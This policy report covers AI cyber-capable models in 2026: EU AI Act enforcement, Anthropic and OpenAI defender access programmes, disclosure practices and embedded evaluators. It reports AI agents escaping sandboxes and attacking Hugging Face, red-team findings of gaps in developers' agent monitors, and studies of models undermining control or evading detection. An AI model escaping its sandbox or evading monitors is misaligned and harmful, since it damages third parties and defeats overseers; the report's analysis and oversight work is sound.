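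The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stanciuc writes that the office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, which may have been a later round. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office's questions to leading developers include whether their models can break out of the environments they run in.

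The AI Act's exemption for research and testing may prevent the Commission from enforcing the law in these cases. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the cases as the first test of the Act's limits.

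An unnamed Commission official read the exemption more narrowly, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

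Scannell's reading follows the text more closely, but it would leave the public unprotected at the stage when models run without safeguards. Two Lawfare articles support applying the Act more broadly. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases to the public. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

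The exemption fits OpenAI's case, which involved unreleased models, better than it fits AISI's test in late July. By then, GPT-5.6 Sol was on general sale and Mythos 5 was available to selected partners, so both were arguably past the stage that the exemption covers. The Commission would face other obstacles in AISI's case, because a British public body ran the test and used versions that no customer could buy.

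Even if the Commission official's reading prevails, the Commission could act only after an agent had escaped its sandbox and done something in Europe. It could then punish the developer for a weak sandbox, but it would have no clear right to inspect the sandbox beforehand.

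## Early access for defenders

Official testers use hacking-capable models with weakened safeguards. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also gave such models to software makers, banks and other companies, so that these companies could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had equally capable models.

This head start works only if defenders fix flaws, and users install the fixes, about as fast as the models find the flaws. Criminals must not gain access with a stolen account or a false application. The models must also stay ahead of others, including those that anyone can download, long enough for the fixes to spread. If the fixing falls behind, early access could do harm, because it leaves defenders with long lists of unrepaired flaws that a thief could steal.

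Defenders may not keep their lead for long. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had roughly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's tests within weeks, and AISI found that the best open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones. Anthropic also wrote on 2 June that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it shortened the exclusive period itself by releasing Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the public.

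### Project Glasswing

The 11 partners that joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing in April include Amazon Web Services, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic promised them and the 40 or so other participants up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. After using up the credits, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. These donations can pay people to fix flaws, but most of the support offered was for finding them, which Mythos Preview had already made cheaper.

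Partners agreed to share what they learned with one another where they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with the older Opus 4.6.

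Progress was much slower in open-source software, where Anthropic scanned for flaws but other people had to fix them. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and agreed with the rating for 1,094. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably covers only flaws already patched, which would make it too low. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic's public ledger shows that the queue was much longer by November.

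Companies had more success patching their own code. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a generally available model. Anthropic says this is because the companies were fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Early access therefore works best for organisations that own the code they scan and employ engineers to repair it.

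In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which any security team can apply to join. Anthropic's newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about two-thirds less than Mythos Preview did.

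### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its programme two months before Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, says that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" can be innocent or malicious, so OpenAI decided to also consider who was asking. Verified users got fewer refusals, though automated classifiers still monitored for suspicious activity. Researchers who needed more access could apply to an invitation-only tier. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits.

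In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse security work less often. Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, described an identity check based on a photo of a government document and found the announcement difficult to follow. Three days later OpenAI named the first participants, a mix of security researchers, software security groups and large companies (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*).

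The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. An impostor would therefore gain a great deal of help with the most dangerous work from Red but very little from Blue, though a model with Blue access might still find flaws for them.

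OpenAI introduced its latest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training the model to stay within the limits a researcher sets, a sensible priority after the summer's incidents. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first.

The table gives the position in early December, based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and the Daybreak guide from OpenAI.

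| Level of access | Who can apply | Intended work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Handling incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Identity check, no default limit on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 users, background checks, evidence of past work |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | 25 users, review involving the US government |
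| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Similar to Anthropic's Defense tier | GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research | Internal use only, unless OpenAI accepts the firm as a partner |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations that already have Red | As for Red, with the newest cyber model | Separate approval, access only from registered internet addresses |

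### Keeping impostors out

Attackers may prefer stealing a vetted user's account to passing the checks themselves. Anthropic requires customers in its Defense tier to replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December it will ban long-lived keys from that tier. OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* compares part of OpenAI's identity check to the know-your-customer checks used in banking.

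OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. Its notice does not give the number of accounts or indicate whether OpenAI should have refused any of their owners. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that identity checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", which is why the company keeps other safeguards in place.

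Monitoring is supposed to catch people who get past the checks. Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days by default, but some customers are exempt and leave no records with the company. A bank has good reason to want this exemption, since its requests could reveal unfixed flaws in its systems. But Anthropic would then have less evidence to investigate if somebody misused the bank's account. Anthropic is developing a compromise that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage and runs automated monitoring there.

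### How companies and governments choose users

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it considered the damage a successful attack could do. It estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to choose 150 organisations, but it gives a hospital or a town's waterworks low priority.

The newer tiers depend more on credentials. An established security testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier with evidence such as a recent CVE record that credits it with finding a flaw. A smaller firm needs at least a year in business, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but demand has slowed its Red Team responses. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and an applicant's "ability to strengthen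 the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large security company can easily claim that ability, but a rural electricity co-operative probably can't.

American officials can also help developers choose "trusted partners" under Executive Order 14409, but the government has published no criteria for the choice. Anthropic reviews each application for its Specialized tier "in collaboration with the US government" and sets no target for how long a review takes. Existing Glasswing members moved straight into that tier, while Anthropic tells most infrastructure operators applying now that the Defense tier is enough. Early members therefore kept an advantage, whether or not their current work requires it.

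Foreign companies' access depends on American policy. When the June export controls took Mythos 5 offline, American organisations were the first to get it back. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. Allied governments are in a better position, and SQ Magazine lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions among OpenAI's government partners. But in September the White House interrupted AISI's access to new models, even though Britain is as close an ally as any of them. A foreign electricity company that builds its security around Mythos needs a plan in case it suddenly loses access.

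### The British government's trial and the banks

The most detailed public account of defenders using these models comes from a British trial in June 2026. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science ministry, ran weekly sessions where teams from nine government organisations used AI to search the government's public code, with help from AISI and NCSC specialists. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 of tokens, or about £32 each.

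That price leaves out the participants' time, which must have cost far more. The 407 weaknesses also include some that departments already knew about and had guarded against in other ways. Still, some of the new ones were critical and could have let an outsider bypass a login, read private data or run their own code. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

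The teams could build their own tools. One team passed each body of code through six AI agents in turn, each of which challenged the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after confirming that a backup mechanism was in place. A team member then checked the results by hand. Another team ran conventional scanners first and gave the model their output as leads. The models could follow a weakness from one service into another, which conventional scanners cannot do.

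The centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how people used it, and that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well. If so, most defenders could start with a model on general sale, and so could attackers. Mozilla's results suggest that the choice of model matters more, because Mythos Preview found over ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6. But Mozilla used the two models on different versions of Firefox and may have searched the later one harder, while the British account gives no scores for individual models. Both could be right if ordinary models find the common mistakes in government websites and only the strongest find what is left in a browser that experts have examined for years.

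The trial covered only code that departments had reviewed before publishing. A second phase will add more departments, more models and unpublished code. Unpublished code may contain more mistakes, but it is also more sensitive to send to an American company. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own cloud systems. In July the NCSC set out plans for Cyber Shield, a national system of defensive AI agents, according to SecurityWeek.

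Banks have published little about their early use of Mythos Preview. In one case Anthropic describes, a criminal took over the email account of a partner bank's customer and made fake phone calls to support a $1.5 million transfer. The model helped the bank detect and stop the payment. The case is useful evidence that the model can spot fraud, but it doesn't show whether banks are repairing their software before attackers catch up.

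### Small defenders and commercial advantage

Glasswing has roughly 200 members, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Three security bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, warned in a joint report that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, CyberScoop reported. Large companies have engineers who can act on a thousand new findings. A small water utility may have only one person looking after all its computers, and a list of a thousand flaws would do little to help that person.

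OpenAI's main reply is *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion commitment to water systems, electricity providers, local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source projects. Greg Brockman, the company's president, announced it to 300 security leaders on 3 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is rated Critical, on the same day.

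OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credit for its own products and wants them to use it up within six months, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. Giving credit costs OpenAI less than giving the same amount in cash, and a utility that comes to rely on Daybreak may become a paying customer when the credit runs out. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* does not guarantee applicants funding or access.

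A utility with no security staff will probably benefit more from the training and technical help that come with the credits than from the credits themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* reports that OpenAI is also running a pilot with MS-ISAC, the information-sharing centre for state and local governments, which already supports thousands of public bodies. Local officials may well read an MS-ISAC alert even if they would never apply to OpenAI.

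Small organisations can also hire a firm that has access to the restricted models. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme in which firms such as Accenture, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike use these models on their customers' behalf. Customers get the findings and help with repairs, but not access to the model. This is a good solution to the shortage of staff, at least for organisations that can pay.

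Early access also gives the chosen firms something to sell that their competitors lack. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete on access to models. OpenAI has replied that defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", and the published tiers let far more firms apply than Glasswing did in April.

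The developers have a conflict of interest because they sell security products themselves. Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, now runs on Mythos 5.2. A start-up that wanted to sell a rival scanner whose customers instruct Mythos directly could not get approval, because Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for such products. The restriction makes sense for safety, since Anthropic could not vet the start-up's customers, but it also protects Anthropic's own product. There is no public evidence that either company has rejected an applicant for being a competitor, but applicants must rely on the developer's own account of its reasons. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run this kind of work, which would remove much of the conflict.

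Volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for the lower tier of either programme, but most of them are short of time. Anthropic is supporting Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers sort and process bug reports, and open-source projects can apply to a fund called 0xDAF for money to fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*. In a five-day sprint organised under Daybreak, researchers raised hundreds of issues and merged dozens of patches, SQ Magazine reported. Sending maintainers finished patches with the bug reports saves them more work than giving them another scanner.

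### The letter of August 2026

On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A week later OpenAI counted more than 150 supporters. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* gives the text, which has requests for four groups:

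- Every organisation should treat cyber defence with the urgency of an ongoing incident and fix its most dangerous weaknesses first. It should scan widely with cheap models and save the best ones for the hardest problems. Where it can't patch a system without interrupting an essential service, it should protect the system in another way.
- Security companies should test defences continuously against the latest models, share threat intelligence, and help operators of critical infrastructure install tools and check that fixes work.
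- Governments should pay for defence where essential services cannot, coordinate the response to attacks, speed up trusted access programmes and "impose costs on attackers".
- AI developers should provide access, money and training, make the actions of AI agents traceable, and share credible threat assessments with governments and maintainers.

The letter's advice to organisations is sound and mostly familiar. Its requests to governments are more self-interested, because public money for AI-powered defence would go largely to companies that signed. The letter sets no deadlines or sums, so nobody can hold a signatory to it, though OpenAI announced its billion dollars of credit a week later.

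The signatories also propose that security companies measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. These are much better measures than the number of flaws found, which was the headline figure in Anthropic's report on Glasswing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such figures for its own access programme.

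## What is kept confidential and what is published

The case for secrecy depends on the kind of material. If Anthropic and OpenAI published flaws that nobody had fixed yet, attackers could start using them the same day, but they would learn almost nothing from the number of flaws the companies' access programmes had helped to fix. The table shows the usual practice in early December 2026.

| Material | Who gains from publication | Who could suffer from it | Usual practice |
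|---|---|---|---|
| Overall test scores | Defenders planning ahead, buyers, voters | A developer whose model looks weak or dangerous | AISI and the developers publish many; the NSA classifies its benchmark |
| Test tasks | Researchers who want to check the test | Testers, because developers can train on the answers | Testers keep many of their hardest tasks private |
| Working methods | Other testers and critics | Possible victims, if a method doubles as a guide to attack | Testers describe the set-up and leave out the attack |
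| Unfixed flaws | Users who could protect themselves at once | Everyone else who runs the software | Finders use coordinated disclosure |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Customers, and developers with the same weakness | Victims of anyone who copies the technique | The developer gets the details, and the public may learn that a weakness exists |
| Incidents | Victims and other testers | The tester's reputation | Testers report voluntarily, weeks or months later |
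| Contract terms | Readers judging an evaluator's independence | The company's bargaining position | Some evaluators and companies publish summaries or excerpts |

Scores are the safest information to publish, because knowing that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs on Zero Energy does not help anyone repeat them. Test tasks are harder to publish safely, because a published task can stay in developers' training data permanently, and its author then has to write another. By contrast, the finder of a software flaw can eventually describe it, since the flaw loses most of its danger once users have installed the fix.

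Weaknesses in safeguards are hard to disclose safely because a developer may block one technique while a close variant still works. METR's *Updates*, the evaluator's list of publications, includes two examples. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI, which also found new vulnerabilities. Customers now know that both companies' monitoring had gaps, which they could not have learned from the companies' assurances.

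### How official testers, industry and developers publish

AISI is unusually open about its own mistakes, as its reports on Zero Energy and the July incident show, but it gives far less detail about the attacks themselves.

The public has often heard about CAISI's findings from the company it tested. OpenAI described how the centre had hijacked ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic reported that it had found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both companies had little reason to withhold these findings, since OpenAI had already fixed the flaw and Anthropic's result was favourable. CAISI and AISI published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but CAISI has announced no testing agreement with that model's developer, so publishing put less access at risk. According to the Associated Press, CAISI had stopped publishing its research by 8 November. The public is therefore likely to learn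 of its findings mainly when developers choose to disclose them.

The Frontier Model Forum's members share specific jailbreaks and warnings only with each other. The material its cyber group publishes after expert review tends to be general. For instance, the group's February 2026 publication discusses how developers' safety frameworks should manage cyber risks.

Developers usually publish a report, known as a system card, with each major model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that its system cards include outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what is relevant, so a tester's own summary is a useful check. METR published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, in each case on the day the model was first released.

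### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would read this material and publish their conclusions. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

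Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR published its first major assessment under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It does not concern hacking, but it shows how redaction works in practice. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information, so METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

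The redactions may have been narrow in purpose, but they removed a lot. Readers get METR's verdict and a fairly good idea of what is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning. That matters more because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have read it differently.

Anthropic said the redactions targeted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who fears a race to build dangerous models may consider this a safety reason. Withholding such information also protects Anthropic's lead over competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction served.

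Withholding part of a report can mislead readers even when every published sentence is true. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public learned of the difference only because an outsider had read both versions and was allowed to discuss them.

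METR has also published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. These reviews suggest that the power to redact has kept much of the evidence from readers but has not stopped METR from publishing criticism.

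### OpenAI's contracts and its four embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's testing contracts. Testers had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Confidential material included the output of unreleased models, the testers' own work for the company, and the terms of the contract. A tester who found a serious danger in an unreleased model would generally have needed OpenAI's consent to warn the public.

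OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that no payment depended on a test's results. In at least one case, it seems to have removed little. METR's Lucas Sato listed what was missing from the public report on GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

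On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will use its internal resources to examine its models and safeguards. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The first assessments cover how models behave during training and internal use, so they should reveal more about whether models act without permission than about how well they can hack.

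Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine their developer's control. Apollo plans two public reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

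Information from conversations is harder for Apollo to publish. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system often fails, for example, Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, though perhaps not what it was.

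Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed account of any of the four agreements. Transluce staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve the staff involved. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report what access OpenAI granted or refused.

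Transluce has editorial control over its report but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because unreleased models were among those that attacked Hugging Face in July. If Transluce found that an internal model was likely to do the same again, it could tell OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, but it could not warn Hugging Face or the public through its report. The committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the unredacted findings.

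In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

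OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz takes a sensible middle position. He welcomes OpenAI voluntarily letting credible outsiders do this work, but does not think it fulfils Altman's promise.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees feeling free to tell them where to look. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A week later the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

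OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust but gave no further details.

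Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

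Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared. A company that invites evaluators in still has secrets that the evaluators do not need to know, and an employee can break the rules with good intentions. The rules may also have been unclear, or managers may have enforced them more strictly because the subject was embarrassing. METR had already published a detailed report on the breach in late August, so the dismissals did not keep that investigation from the public.

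They could still affect the next one. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal at OpenAI. Employees cannot tell from the company's brief statement which conversations with METR are safe, so the cautious choice is to say less. The approved lists that OpenAI introduced five weeks later give employees a clearer rule but let fewer people speak freely.

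### What publication achieves and what it risks

Published results help defenders most when they show what a model does badly. Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection gives a company a reason to spend on monitoring. Buyers can use the same results to compare products. Voters need less technical detail, but they cannot judge whether a government is too strict or too lax with developers without knowing what its tests found or how it responded.

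Publication also lets people find errors, including errors in the criticism. VulnCheck used Anthropic's public ledger to question the pace of repairs, and others used it to challenge VulnCheck's conclusions. Neither would have been possible if Anthropic had published only the total number of flaws found.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) supports outside audits but thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' claims. Accountants can audit a company because accounting has agreed rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test. In her view, the field cannot develop standards while it relies on judgements that others cannot examine. METR's experience at Anthropic supports her, since experts who saw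 the evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

The case for secrecy is strong for working exploits and unfixed flaws, but weaker for scores and general findings. The AI-assisted attackers that the NCSC observed this autumn did not need new weaknesses or secret test results. That could change as attackers get better models, but keeping scores secret would not protect an organisation that has left old flaws unpatched.

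Publishing test tasks can also spoil them, as GPT-6 Astra's much lower score on the rebuilt ExploitBench suggests. This is a good reason to keep tasks private, but not to hide how many attempts the model had, whether its safeguards were on, or what went wrong during the test.

Companies may also share less, or look less carefully, if they must publish whatever they find. According to PulseAugur's summary of a June 2025 note on what developers should disclose, METR warned that a duty to report risks can give a developer an incentive not to discover them. Last summer, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to search its own records, but a lawsuit and a federal demand for documents also followed. Another developer's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to look. Legal protection for prompt, voluntary reports would reduce the incentive not to look, as the 2015 sharing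 law does for threat data.

### Delay, summaries, restricted circulation and audits

**Delaying publication** works best for secrets that expire, such as a software flaw once users have patched it. It works poorly for judgements about a model's safety, because developers soon replace the model. METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models 113 days later, after the company had released Opus 5.5. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. If that clause freed a tester in December 2026, they could discuss their work on o1, which OpenAI's later models overtook long ago.

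A summary can be published in time for a model's launch, as METR's were for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5. But whoever writes it chooses which facts to include and how to phrase them. "Less than two" and "roughly two" are both fair descriptions of 1.97, but give readers quite different impressions. A range would have been better, and would probably have revealed little about how Anthropic trains its models.

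Restricted circulation gets sensitive details to the people who can act on them. It can also be a way to avoid scrutiny. Critics suspect this of the White House's review framework, which The Next Web reports is unclassified but not public.

Project Glasswing shows why limits on sharing need to be flexible. A partner bank may find a flaw in a product that only its maker can repair, and that maker may be outside the project. Anthropic has changed the project's confidentiality rules so that partners can pass findings on. This should bring more flaws to the people who can fix them, though each additional recipient could also leak them. Small organisations that are overlooked still have to wait for the public advisory.

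The last option is an **independent audit** of results that remain secret. When Anthropic published a redacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and judged the redactions by four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were sound. METR took a similar approach with several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It gave each company a private report, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report.

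Audits like these catch misleading omissions, but they put many companies' secrets in one small organisation. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and probed its public systems in May in a failed attempt to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both cases as near misses and spent more on security. METR (2026) also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the risk of a leak but leaves fewer colleagues who can check the analysis.

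Auditors may have commercial ties as well. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement closely resembles contract work. Transluce avoids the problem of payment but still needs OpenAI's permission for access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may be negotiating its future access while it finishes its report on the first pilot.
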